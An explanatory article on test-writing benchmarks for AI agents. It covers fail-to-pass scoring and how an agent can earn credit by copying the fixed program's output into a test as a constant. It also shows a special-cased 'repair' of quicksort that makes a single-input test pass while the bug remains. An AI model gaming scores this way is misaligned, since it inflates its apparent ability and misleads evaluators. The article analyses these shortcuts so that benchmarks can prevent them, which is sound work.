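# Hard-coded expected outputs in test-writing benchmarks: how copied constants earn passes and how benchmark designs prevent it

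## How a generated test is scored, and how a copied output can pass

A software test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result. Developers write tests to find bugs and to notice when a fixed bug comes back. Researchers now also give this work to AI agents, which are language models that can open and edit files and run commands by themselves. A test-writing benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an automatic score. In a typical task, the agent receives a program with a known bug and some description of what the program should do, and has to write a test that exposes the bug.

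The benchmark runs each generated test on a buggy version of the program and on a fixed version, which is the same program with the reference fix applied. The reference fix is the correction that the benchmark treats as right (many papers call it the "golden patch"). A test earns credit if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed version. This rule, called fail-to-pass, needs no human judge, so a benchmark can easily apply it to thousands of tests.

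An agent can also pass this scoring without working out what the program should do. If it learns what the fixed version prints, it can write that output into its test as a constant. The test then fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one, as required. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "trivial passes" and opens with a faulty sorting program small enough to follow the whole mechanism by hand.

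### Inputs, outputs and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output it produces, and the oracle, which decides whether that output is correct. The oracle is usually the difficult part because it needs a source for the right answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a record of inputs and observed outputs to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no verdict for most inputs. The paper contrasts this with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that has the right answer for everything and that nobody possesses outside trivial cases.

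The simplest oracle is a constant. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, describes a test case as a check for a specific response to a particular set of inputs. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) gives the standard beginner's example, which tests a list-reversing function by applying it to [1, 2, 3] and comparing the result with the hard-coded expected value [3, 2, 1]. A test with one known input and one known answer is what most programmers mean by a unit test. Its oracle covers only that input and is only as reliable as the basis for the expected answer.

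Now the sorting program. Quicksort picks one element of a list, the pivot, puts the smaller elements to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then does the same again on each side. The version below follows the one in the PBT-Bench paper, with the steps spelled out:

```python
def quicksort(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [v for v in rest if v < pivot]
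    larger = [v for v in rest if v > pivot]   # the fault is here
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

On [3, 1, 3], the pivot is the first 3. The 1 is smaller, so it goes left. The second 3 is neither smaller nor larger than the pivot, so the program drops it and returns [1, 3]. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes the fault by sending the second 3 right, and the program then returns [1, 3, 3].

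Equal values stay together through the recursion until one of them becomes the pivot, when the buggy version drops the rest. It therefore returns each distinct value once, in increasing order, and its output is wrong exactly when the list contains a repeat. The inputs on which a bug produces wrong output are its trigger region. Outside that region, for example on [5, 2, 9], the two versions return the same output, so a test that checks only outputs cannot distinguish them.

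### Running one test on two versions

Suppose an agent submits the following test.

```python
def test_repeated_value():
    assert quicksort([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3, 3]
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail if the comparison after it is false. The benchmark's scoring program, or harness, runs the test on the buggy version, where it fails because [1, 3] is not [1, 3, 3], and then on the fixed version, where it passes. The agent earns the credit. Other constants and inputs fare differently:

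| Input | Asserted output | On the buggy version | On the fixed version | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] | fails | passes | yes |
| [3, 1, 3] | [1, 3] | passes | fails | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | [7] | fails | fails | no |
| [5, 2, 9] | [2, 5, 9] | passes | passes | no |

The row with [7] shows that a nonsense constant is enough to make a test fail on the buggy version, which the agent can confirm by running that version. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing a test that also passes on the fixed version, which the agent is not supposed to have. Copying the correct output into the test meets this second requirement.

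The row with [1, 3] represents an agent that runs the buggy program and records its output as the expected value. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle implementation-derived. It treats the code's current behavior as correct, so it catches later changes but misses a bug that is already present. Such a test earns no credit under the fail-to-pass rule. The rule therefore screens out constants copied from the buggy version, but not those copied from the fixed one.

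Benchmarks usually report the fail-to-pass rate, which *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) defines as the percentage of generated tests that fail on the original code and pass after the fix. Even tests written by developers don't always meet this standard. In the paper's initial set of 293 Java tasks, drawn from two existing collections, some of the developers' tests passed on both versions of the code. Removing tasks without fail-to-pass behaviour, along with duplicates, left 250.

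Benchmarks where the agent writes the repair use the same vocabulary. *StatePortal* (2026) explains that the tests in these benchmarks are given, and a candidate patch counts as correct when it makes every fail-to-pass test succeed. Other tests, called pass-to-pass, pass both before and after the real repair and guard against patches that break something else. Test-writing benchmarks instead keep the two programs constant and evaluate the test.

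In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluations, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) take credit for a test to establish only that the test distinguishes those two program states. The test may still encode only one example of the requirement. It may also depend on a detail specific to the reference fix, such as the wording of a message, so that a different and equally good repair would fail it.

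### The pass condition for a constant

The rule is simple enough to write down exactly. Let B(x) be the output of the buggy version on input x, and F(x) the output of the fixed version. Assume that both programs give the same output every time they run on the same input, and count a crash as an output that equals no constant. A test with input x and constant c passes on a program when the program returns c on x. It therefore earns fail-to-pass credit exactly when

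F(x) = c and B(x) ≠ c.

A constant can satisfy both parts only if the two versions return different values on x, and the constant must then be F(x), the fixed version's output. Writing a creditable test with one input and one constant therefore requires only finding such an x and knowing F(x).

Anyone who can run both versions can produce a passing test mechanically, by trying random inputs until the outputs differ and then copying the fixed version's output into the test. In the quicksort example, 28% of all three-element lists of digits from 0 to 9 contain a repeat (1 − 10·9·8/1000), so a dozen random lists have about a 98% chance of including at least one on which the outputs differ. This doesn't require knowing that the program is meant to sort. The search doesn't require the buggy version either, because a single test may contain many input-output pairs and fails if any of them does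 not match. A test containing fifty random lists and the fixed version's outputs for them would almost certainly be enough.

Real bugs are often triggered by such a small share of possible inputs that a dozen random tries are unlikely to find one. Access to the fixed source code helps there too, because the difference between the two versions shows where to look. Someone who sees `>` become `>=` will first try a list with equal elements.

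Differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same inputs and examines where they disagree, is a respectable technique. Wu and colleagues consider its evidence strongest when the task allows the input and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. The copying agent skips the check against the requirement, and the pass condition doesn't force it to make one. Let S(x) be the output required by the specification, meaning whatever describes the program's intended behaviour. An agent that reasons correctly asserts c = S(x) and earns credit only if F(x) = S(x) and B(x) ≠ S(x). An agent that copies asserts c = F(x) and earns credit wherever the two versions differ. On inputs where they differ, both agents earn credit if the reference fix is right, but only the copying agent does if the fix is wrong, so copying never scores lower than correct reasoning.

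### The pass condition for a property

Each constant also covers very little, which has long given testers another reason to look beyond constants. Hughes gives the example of running the list-reversal test on random lists. The inputs are not known in advance, so the programmer cannot compute the expected results beforehand. Code that predicts them would be a second copy of the function under test, which would take a lot of work to write and would probably repeat the same misconceptions. The programmer can instead check a property, a statement that should hold for every valid input. For example, reversing a list twice should give back the original list.

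Property-based testing checks such a statement on many automatically generated inputs. The usual Python tool is Hypothesis, a library that by default runs each test on 100 randomly generated inputs. The programmer describes the kind of input, such as "lists of integers" or "lists of integers or floating-point numbers", with an input generator, which the library calls a strategy. For sorting, the natural property is that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times.

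```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sorts(items):
    result = quicksort(items)
    assert all(result[i] <= result[i + 1]
               for i in range(len(result) - 1))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

The `@given` line attaches the generator, and `Counter` counts how often each element occurs. On the buggy version, the order check always passes because the output is sorted even when it is incomplete, so the failure comes from the comparison of counts. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input, simplifying it step by step to make it easier to debug. The smallest list that exposes this fault is [0, 0], for which the buggy version returns [0].

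Write φ(x, y) for "output y is acceptable for input x". The harness runs the test once on each version, and the generator may draw different inputs each time, so let X be the inputs drawn for the buggy version and X′ those drawn for the fixed version. The property test earns credit exactly when

φ(x, B(x)) is false for at least one x in X, and φ(x, F(x)) is true for every x in X′.

This test checks a rule instead of comparing the output with a constant c. The rule must hold for inputs its author has never seen, so copying the single output [1, 3, 3] doesn't help on [8, 8, 2]. However, whether the test catches a bug depends partly on chance. If a share q of the generator's draws exposes the bug, then 100 independent draws expose it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^100. That is about 63% for q = 1% and under 10% for q = 0.1%. These figures are approximate because Hypothesis does not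 draw quite independently. Even with a correct property, the test can miss the bug altogether if the generator rarely produces inputs that expose it.

A property can also be too weak. The example on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function by checking that the output is in order and that input and output are equal as sets. Sets ignore repetition, so the buggy quicksort passes both checks on every list of integers, and a test built on them would earn no credit for this bug. Hughes's double reversal is also too weak, since a function that returns its input unchanged passes it, while the unit test with [3, 2, 1] would catch the error. *Testing Functions II*, a set of beginners' notes from the University of Toronto, describes this as a trade in which the programmer covers many more inputs but accepts a less precise description of the output. Occasionally the description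 can be complete. According to the notes, three checks are enough to define a function that counts even numbers in a list: zero for the empty list, one more after adding an even number, and no change after adding an odd one. "In order, and a permutation of the input" is also complete, because for any list of integers only one output meets both conditions.

The practical difference between the two types of test appears when somebody attempts a repair. Consider this one:

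```python
def quicksort(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 3]:
        return [1, 3, 3]
    ...  # the faulty code, unchanged
```

The test that asserts [1, 3, 3] now passes, but the property test still fails on [0, 0]. The program is as broken as before, except on a few lists that reach [3, 1, 3] during the recursion, such as [5, 3, 1, 3]. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls a wrong fix of this type an "input-specific shortcut". The paper's experiments used such fixes, among others, as mutants (copies of a program with a deliberate fault) to find out which generated tests would fail to catch them. A language model wrote the mutants. Tests that accept wrong fixes also occur in real projects, including the mathematics library SymPy.

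This weakness comes from testing only one input, whether or not the expected output was copied. A developer who understands sorting may write the same test with [3, 1, 3], and the special-cased repair will still pass it.

Writing a test as a property does not by itself prevent copying. If the generator only ever produces [3, 1, 3] and the "property" is that the output equals [1, 3, 3], the longer condition reduces to the shorter one. An agent with access to the fixed source could also paste the whole corrected function into its test and require the function and its copy to agree on random lists. This is Hughes's second copy of the implementation, except that the agent doesn't have to write it. A property over varied inputs does exclude the easiest form of copying, in which the agent needs only one output and no understanding of how it was produced.

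### Where the constant comes from

For the test with [1, 3, 3] there are at least five possible origins.

- The agent can reason from the specification. Sorting puts all elements in order, the input has two 3s and a 1, so the output must be [1, 3, 3].
- The bug report can contain the answer. Users often write what they expected next to what they got, and a report with "expected [1, 3, 3], got [1, 3]" leaves little more than typing to do.
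- The documentation can contain it, either as a rule from which the value follows or as a worked example with its output.
- The agent can remember it. Many benchmarks draw on public software, and the repaired code and its tests may have been part of the model's training data.
- The agent can take it from the fixed code, by running the program or by reading it.

A constant that follows from a specification is legitimate, and most tests consist of such constants. Constants taken from a bug report or the documentation are also legitimate, with some reservations. For Mughal and Bilal, a specification is any explicit description of intended behaviour that a person could inspect, whether a formal rule or a sentence in a comment. A user's statement of what should have happened fits that definition well enough. Copying the expected value from a report shows little more than careful reading, but the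 value still rests on somebody's view of what the program should do. Worked examples in documentation are a little less certain, because a maintainer may have produced them by running the program.

Credit for a constant taken from the fixed version's output rather than from a specification is a trivial pass. Constants recalled from memory are harder to classify. A model that knows what sorting is has learned a specification, but one that reproduces the exact string an obscure date library prints, because the published test was in its training data, has indirectly copied the fixed version's output. The two can look alike from the outside. Mughal and Bilal treat the model's own knowledge as a separate source of authority, which they call model-parametric, because no document can be cited to support it. Wu and colleagues record training-data exposure separately from what an agent could see while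 it worked, and note that even a test hidden from the agent may concern material from its training.

Fail-to-pass credit depends only on the text of the test and the two versions of the program, not on how the agent obtained the expected output. If one agent derives [1, 3, 3] from the meaning of sorting and another copies it from a run of the fixed version, both submit the same line of code and earn the same credit. No refinement of the pass condition can change this as long as the condition depends only on the finished test. The central observation of Mughal and Bilal's review is closely related. Two assertions with identical syntax can rest on different grounds, so the question is what one would point to in defending the verdict. Of the 83 studies they reviewed, 42 describe oracles that reach a verdict without an external specification.

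A constant can still be evidence of copying when the specification allows more than one correct output. Suppose a program sorts people by year of birth, and its documentation doesn't mention ties. Two people born in 1990 can then appear in either order. If a test requires the order that the fixed version produces, either it matches by chance or the order was copied from the fixed version's output, or from the buggy version's if that version handles ties the same way. Sorting integers provides no such evidence, because each input has only one correct output.

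A copied constant does not by itself make a test bad. Mughal and Bilal say that their conceptual ranking of sources reflects how well one could defend a verdict, not how often the verdict is wrong, and that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked reference program. Developers who want to keep a repaired program's behavior from changing have good reason to record its current output and compare later versions with it. The test with [1, 3, 3] would serve them equally well no matter who wrote it or how. However, copying makes a pass weaker evidence of the agent's ability. In the situation a benchmark is meant to imitate, someone has found or suspects a bug and no fixed version exists yet, so an agent that relied on the fixed version would have nothing to copy. For this reason, Wu and colleagues want evaluations to state which source supplies the expected outcome alongside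 the result.

### What copying does to a pass rate

A small tally with invented agents and figures illustrates the size of the damage. Each agent is given 100 tasks with one bug each.

| Agent | Constants worked out from the specification | Constants copied from the fixed version | Fail-to-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | 85% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

Agents 1 and 2 are equally good at working out what a program should do, but agent 2 also had access to the fixed versions. It used them on 45 of the 60 tasks it could not solve on its own, which more than doubled its score. Agent 2 ranks well above agent 3 on a leaderboard, although agent 3 solved 50% more tasks than agent 2 by its own reasoning.

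In general, if an agent can solve a share s of the tasks and copies on a share a of the remainder, its fail-to-pass rate r is

r = s + (1 − s)·a.

For agent 2 that is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85. Copying also shrinks the differences between agents when they all do it. If agent 3 has the same access and copies as often, its rate rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. Its real lead of 20 percentage points over agent 2 shrinks to 5, which can easily be noise on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Benchmarks whose tasks contain several bugs each tend to report bug recall, the share of known bugs that an agent's tests expose, and the same arithmetic applies with bugs in place of tasks.

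The tally assumes that agents copy only when they are stuck, but an agent with access to the fixed version has no particular reason to wait until then. If it copies every time, its pass rate approaches 100% whether s is high or close to zero, so the rate can't be used to estimate s.

Calculating an agent's ability from a published pass rate requires knowing how often it copied on tasks it could not solve, which the rate does not show. A reported 85% is consistent with an ability of 85% if the agent never copied, 70% if it copied on half of the tasks it could not solve, and 40% if it copied on three quarters of them. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a record of what the agent read and ran, or a task designed so that the agent cannot get the fixed version's output or gains nothing from it.

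## Test generators given the fixed program: evaluations on Defects4J

Long before language models wrote tests, researchers openly gave automatic test generators the fixed program. Most of these generators couldn't read a specification, so they had to get their expected values by running whatever program they received.

### Recording a program's output

EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, starts with short sequences of method calls and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the sequences that reach more of the program's branches. Randoop, another Java tool, chains randomly chosen calls. *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calls such a sequence the test prefix. The prefix brings the program into some state, which the oracle then checks. To get an oracle, either tool runs the prefix and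 writes the result into the test as the expected value. This implementation-derived oracle is usually called a regression oracle in this field.

A program that is already wrong produces a wrong oracle. Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *TOGA*, give the example of a stack whose `pop` method does nothing. Recording its state after one push and one pop gives a test like this:

```java
Stack<Integer> stack = new Stack<>();
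stack.push(7);
stack.pop();
assertFalse(stack.isEmpty());
```

The stack should be empty, so the assertion contradicts the program's intended behavior, but the test passes. On a correct stack, the same procedure would have produced `assertTrue`, again without any information about how a stack should behave.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, write that both tools assert current behaviour, while Dinella and colleagues mention only that Randoop checks for crashes, which is a cruder check. The broken stack passes that check too, because it raises no exception when popped while empty, though it should.

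Under the fail-to-pass rule, a test gets no credit if its expected output was recorded on the buggy version. If the output was recorded on the fixed version, the test gets credit as long as the two versions behave differently on its input.

### A regression-testing experiment

Defects4J 2.0.0 is a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Each bug has an entry in an issue tracker, and the project's developers fixed it in a single commit. The collection's curators cut each fix down by hand to the part that repairs the bug. The buggy and fixed versions differ only in that repair, so a test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one must have triggered the bug.

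In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) applied Randoop, EvoSuite and Agitar to the 357 bugs then in Defects4J. For each bug, they generated tests on the fixed version, ran them on the buggy version and counted the failures.

Giving a test generator the fixed program models a real situation, although it may look like giving the answer away. *Automated Unit Testing of Evolving Software* (Shamshiri, 2016) describes a self-driving car that drives itself to the factory once it has covered 5,000 miles and its maintenance-free years are over. A new developer tidies up the condition but types `<=` instead of `<`, so the car may go a year late. A test recorded before the change, with 5,000 miles and the first maintenance year as input, expects `true` and fails afterwards. The test could record the correct output because the correct program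 came first. The Defects4J experiment recreates this order with real bugs by treating the repaired program as the original and the buggy one as the later change.

Together the three tools detected 55.7% of the bugs (about 199), but only 19.9% of the individual test suites detected a bug. According to *Paper Reading Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults* (2022), a reader's notes on the study, the researchers generated ten suites per tool and bug to allow for chance, and removed flaky tests, whose results can change from run to run.

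The tools had the correct output for every input they tried, so wrong expected values can't explain the 44% of bugs they missed. In those cases, the tools lacked either an input that exposed the bug or an assertion on the part of the result that was wrong. Consistent with this, Shamshiri and colleagues recommend that generators get better at reaching the faulty statements, carrying the faulty state through to a visible output, checking that output with more sensitive assertions, and simulating outside conditions such as the date. Gay found something similar in *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation*, where EvoSuite, again working from the fixed versions, detected seven of 16 bugs from a library for JSON data.

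So 55.7% estimates how often recorded tests would catch such bugs if somebody introduced them into working code, not how often the tools find bugs that are already there. For existing bugs, the tools could record outputs only from the buggy version, so only a crash could reveal a bug.

### TOGA and inputs shaped by the fix

Dinella and colleagues trained TOGA on developer-written tests to try to supply the missing expected behavior. It takes a test prefix, the signature of the method under test and the method's documentation comment, but does not need the method's code. From these it builds a short list of candidate oracles (the call raises an exception, the value is null, the value equals a certain constant) and ranks them with two neural networks.

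To evaluate bug finding, Dinella and colleagues ran EvoSuite on the fixed versions in Defects4J and replaced the assertions it recorded with TOGA's. TOGA took the variable to check from the original assertions but supplied its own expected values. TOGA found 57 of the 835 bugs, including 30 that no other method in the comparison found.

The prefixes, however, still came from the fixed version. Suppose a date library mishandles 29 February and the fix adds a branch for that day. When EvoSuite runs on the fixed version, it searches for a date that enters the new branch, because doing so increases coverage. The buggy version has no such branch, so EvoSuite would try 29 February only by luck. The fixed code can therefore lead the generator to inputs that trigger the bug, even if no one copies an output.

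Liu and colleagues measured the effect by running the evaluation both ways. They gave EvoSuite three minutes per program and repeated this ten times with different random seeds, so the counts in the table are averages. Precision is the share of tests failing on the buggy version that reveal the bug. A false alarm is a test that fails on both versions.

| Oracle | Prefixes from | Bugs found | Precision | Bug-revealing tests | False alarms |
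|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGA | fixed version | 104.2 | 1.13% | 288.0 | 25,237.6 |
| TOGA | buggy version | 64.4 | 0.38% | 110.7 | 29,099.4 |
| NoException | buggy version | 44.4 | 0.77% | 73.5 | 9,415.9 |

With prefixes from the fixed version, TOGA appeared to find 61.8% more bugs. This figure compares two runs that differ only in where the prefixes came from. The original count of 57 bugs is lower than the count from either run, but it is not the right comparison. When Liu and colleagues first repeated the published procedure, they got 96.4 bugs, and they suspect that different hardware gave them better prefixes. They then fixed the scoring code, which had discarded a whole class of tests whenever one of them did not compile, and the count rose to 104.2.

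It therefore measures inflation through inputs, not through copied outputs, which TOGA's evaluation mostly avoided by discarding the recorded values. The fixed version's code helps a test reach the trigger region, and its output supplies the expected value. The generators in the 2015 experiment had both kinds of help, so the 55.7% figure includes both effects, and neither study isolates the effect of copied outputs. Subtracting one study's result from the other's wouldn't isolate it either, because the tools and the sets of bugs differ.

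Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even the more realistic run keeps one advantage. EvoSuite generated prefixes only for the classes that the fix changes, and a developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't know which classes those are.

### TOGA against a check for crashes

The precision of 0.38% means that a developer would have to look through more than 260 failing tests to find one that reveals a bug. Dinella and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 25%, which sounds far better because it divides the false alarms by all tests that behave the same on both versions, including those that pass on both. The run with buggy-version prefixes had 29,000 false alarms and, judging by the published rates, roughly 100,000 tests that passed on both versions. No developer would look at those passing tests, but including them lowers the false positive rate.

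NoException, the baseline in the last row of the table, has no neural network and writes no assertions. It runs EvoSuite's test prefixes and reports any exception as a failure. It found 69% as many bugs as TOGA, with twice the precision. On average, TOGA also found 39.7 of NoException's 44.4 bugs, so checking for exceptions was enough to find about 61% of TOGA's bugs, plus nearly five that TOGA missed.

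TOGA's own results by type of oracle support the same conclusion. Oracles that expected no exception found 39.7 bugs. Assertions about values, the only type comparable to a hard-coded expected value, found 18.2, with a precision of 0.16%, and produced well over half of the false alarms. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), a second re-evaluation from the same year, reported that TOGA chose the wrong type of oracle 24% of the time, that more than 47% of the assertions it generated were false positives, and that the correct ones raised fault detection by only 0.3% over earlier work.

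TOGA beat the NoException baseline when Liu and colleagues ranked the failing tests by how unusual they were. A developer who read only the top test for each bug would find 15.19 bugs with TOGA and 13.74 with NoException. With the tests in random order, the developer would find 9.89 with TOGA and 11.81 with NoException. These figures are out of date as a measure of ability, since TOGA's networks were small models tuned for one job. The difference between the two runs comes from the evaluation design and would arise with any oracle that benefits from better inputs.

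### Buggy code in the prompt

Language models can read a specification, but they can also take their expectations from the code they are given, and their mistakes then resemble the stack test above. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. One of their examples is a Java method for comparing texts, which should treat the string "abc" and a `StringBuilder` object containing "abc" as equal. The buggy version returns `false` for this pair, and a model that saw the buggy code wrote a test requiring `false`.

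The definition is stricter than an earlier one, which counted every test that passes on the buggy version. About 94% of those tests also pass on the fixed version, so they are merely uninformative.

Zhao and colleagues took 318 methods with 233 bugs from a later version of Defects4J and had eleven models write tests for them, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each prompt contained the method's signature and its surroundings in the class. One condition added the method's buggy code, and another added the fixed code. A third added no code, and a fourth replaced the code with a description that the model had first written from the buggy version. Each model produced about 3,500 tests in each condition that included the code. The table gives the average number per model of misguided tests and of effective tests, which earn fail-to-pass credit.

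| What the prompt contained | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 137.69 (3.84%) | 104.15 (2.98%) |
| Fixed code | 16.46 (0.46%) | 304.08 (8.51%) |
| Description written from the buggy code | 113.00 (2.69%) | 186.77 (4.50%) |
| Neither code nor description | 64.38 (1.62%) | 95.38 (2.52%) |

Giving the models the fixed code instead of the buggy code nearly triples the number of effective tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations using only bug-free code probably overestimated how well models detect bugs. As in the 2015 experiment, the gain combines better inputs with better expected values. In the last row, where the models did not see the method's code, they wrote almost as many effective tests as with the buggy code and fewer than half as many misguided ones.

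In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the tests constant and changed only the code in the prompt. They measured the probability a model assigned to each existing test, as the average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). With DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests scored −1.21 with the buggy code and −1.31 with the fixed code, so the buggy code made each token about 10% more likely on average. Effective tests scored higher with the fixed code (−1.23) than with the buggy code (−1.30).

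The models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, are no longer current. Within this group, though, the models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90.

The frequently repeated fall in fault detection from 25% to about 14% comes from a different experiment on much smaller programs. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve short Python tasks from three public benchmarks. They kept solutions that returned wrong results, left out those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Each model then wrote tests either in a new conversation that showed only the task description, or in a continued conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty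 solution. The tests detected 25% of the faults in the first case and about 14% in the second. All five models did worse after the faulty code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test triggered a fault, which means the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs on the test's input, whether or not the expected value was right. Tests written from the description alone often had the lowest triggering rate but the highest detection rate, so worse inputs don't explain the fall in detection. The expected values probably do, although the researchers did not check their correctness directly. Asking a model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not close the gap, and adding the task description to a prompt containing the faulty code helped by only about two points.

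### Coverage scores take the given code as correct

In both experiments, a test that asserts the buggy output at least gets no credit. Many evaluations of test generators run only one version of the program. They score tests by whether they pass on that version and by coverage, the share of its lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage does not measure whether the expected value is right. If the code has a bug, an assertion copied from its output passes and gets full credit, while a correct assertion fails and the generator changes or discards it.

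Charoosaei and colleagues tested the consequences on 145 past code changes in three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They inserted artificial faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code and covered those lines. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed with it and failed without it. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, and the generated test required the default call to raise an error.

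Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault. A test that reveals a fault fails on the faulty code, so an ordinary generator would have discarded it. Charoosaei and colleagues instead kept tests that were still failing when the turns ran out. The faults were artificial, and some of those the tests revealed were unrealistically obvious, so the share of revealing tests is likely higher than it would be for real faults.

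### TestEvo-Bench: writing tests with the new code at hand

*TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) also uses pairs of program versions, taken from changes to open-source Java projects, to evaluate current agents. In its 746 test-generation tasks, an agent writes tests for a change that a developer has already made. A test succeeds if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. The best two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached a success rate of 77.5%.

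The agents work in a copy of the project that contains the new code. The instructions supply the commands for running it and require the agents to make sure their tests pass on it. The prompt lists the changed methods and the names of the tests to write, but it doesn't include a bug report or otherwise explain the purpose of the change. An agent may find some of that explanation in the project's comments. Otherwise, the new code is its only source for an expected value.

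In one task, a method looks for a call to `eval` in a piece of text. The old code required the whole text to match the pattern, and the new code accepts a match anywhere in it. The developer's test checks, among other things, that the method returns `true` for a longer expression ending in `eval(p_sub_rule)`. An agent could run the new method on such an expression, see `true` and assert it. The old code returns `false` for the same expression, so the test succeeds.

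The failures fit a task in which the agents don't have to work out the correct output. At most 0.4% of the tests ran and failed on the new code. The most common failure for all four agents, at 17% to 20%, was a test that passed on both versions and so missed the change. Finding an input on which the old and new code behave differently remains difficult, as it was for EvoSuite on the fixed versions of Defects4J.

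A test that cannot compile on the old code counts as failing there. If the change adds a method, any test that calls the method and passes on the changed code therefore succeeds, however weak its assertion. Most assertions were probably stronger than this, because the agents' passing tests caught 55% to 57% of small faults deliberately inserted into the changed lines, slightly more than the developers' own tests did.

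The 77.5% success rate measures how often an agent can identify what a change altered and record it in a working test. Developers need such tests, and taking the expected value from the new code is reasonable as long as the change is right. However, the rate does not measure how often the agent finds bugs, because if the developer's change had introduced a bug, a test that recorded the wrong output as expected would have counted as a success.

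## SWT-Bench: writing a test from a bug report

Unlike TestEvo-Bench, *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does not let agents run the new code and record what it returns. It gives an agent the buggy version of a project and the text of an issue, a problem report that a user has filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and asks for tests that reproduce the problem. Only the harness has the reference fix, which it uses only to score the finished tests. The agent must therefore get the expected value from another source, and some issues include it in the user's report.

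### From repair tasks to test-writing tasks

SWT-Bench reuses the data of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that has an agent repair a reported bug and checks the repair with the developers' tests. SWT-Bench instead has the agent write the tests and uses the developers' repair to evaluate them. Mündler and colleagues point out that any repair task can be converted this way, even one without developer-written tests, because the scoring requires only a fix.

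SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one fail-to-pass test, which gave 2,294 tasks. For SWT-Bench, Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of these because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the fixed version, leaving 1,983. A Lite set of 276 tasks is cheaper to run, and most recent papers also use a manually checked set of 433 called Verified. The average issue is 318 words long and concerns a project with more than 300,000 lines of code.

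An agent succeeds on a task if it writes at least one fail-to-pass test and no test fails on the fixed version. A test fails whenever running it raises an error, so a false assertion and a misspelled import both count as failures.

Without the second condition, an agent unsure whether the sorting program should return [1, 3, 3] or [3, 3, 1] could earn credit by submitting one test for each answer. The condition also penalizes agents that don't try this. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to projects in eight programming languages. The best agent it tested, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, wrote at least one test that failed on the buggy version in 89% of tasks and at least one fail-to-pass test in 79%, but succeeded in only 65%. In 14% of tasks, it reproduced the bug but lost the credit because something else failed after the fix.

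Sometimes an agent fails because of a test it didn't write. Catch2, a C++ testing framework, has an existing test that compares the combined output of many other tests with a saved copy. An agent added four tests for a reported bug, and all four failed before the fix and passed after it. But their results changed the combined output, so the existing test failed and the agent received no credit.

### Change coverage

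The success rate gives no partial credit, so Mündler and colleagues also measure how much of the repaired code the new tests execute. In words, the formula is

change coverage = (removed lines that the new tests run on the buggy version + added lines that they run on the fixed version) ÷ (all executable removed and added lines).

A modified line counts once as removed and once as added. The new tests get credit for a line if it runs more often with them than with the project's existing tests alone. A line counts as executable if the existing tests or the developers' tests for the fix run it, which excludes documentation changes, for example.

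In the quicksort example, the fix modifies one line, so the denominator is 2. A test asserting that `quicksort([5, 2, 9])` returns [2, 5, 9] runs that line in both versions and gets 100%, although it misses the bug. A test asserting that `quicksort([3, 1, 3])` returns [7] also gets 100%. As with the coverage scores in the Defects4J studies, the expected value does not affect the score.

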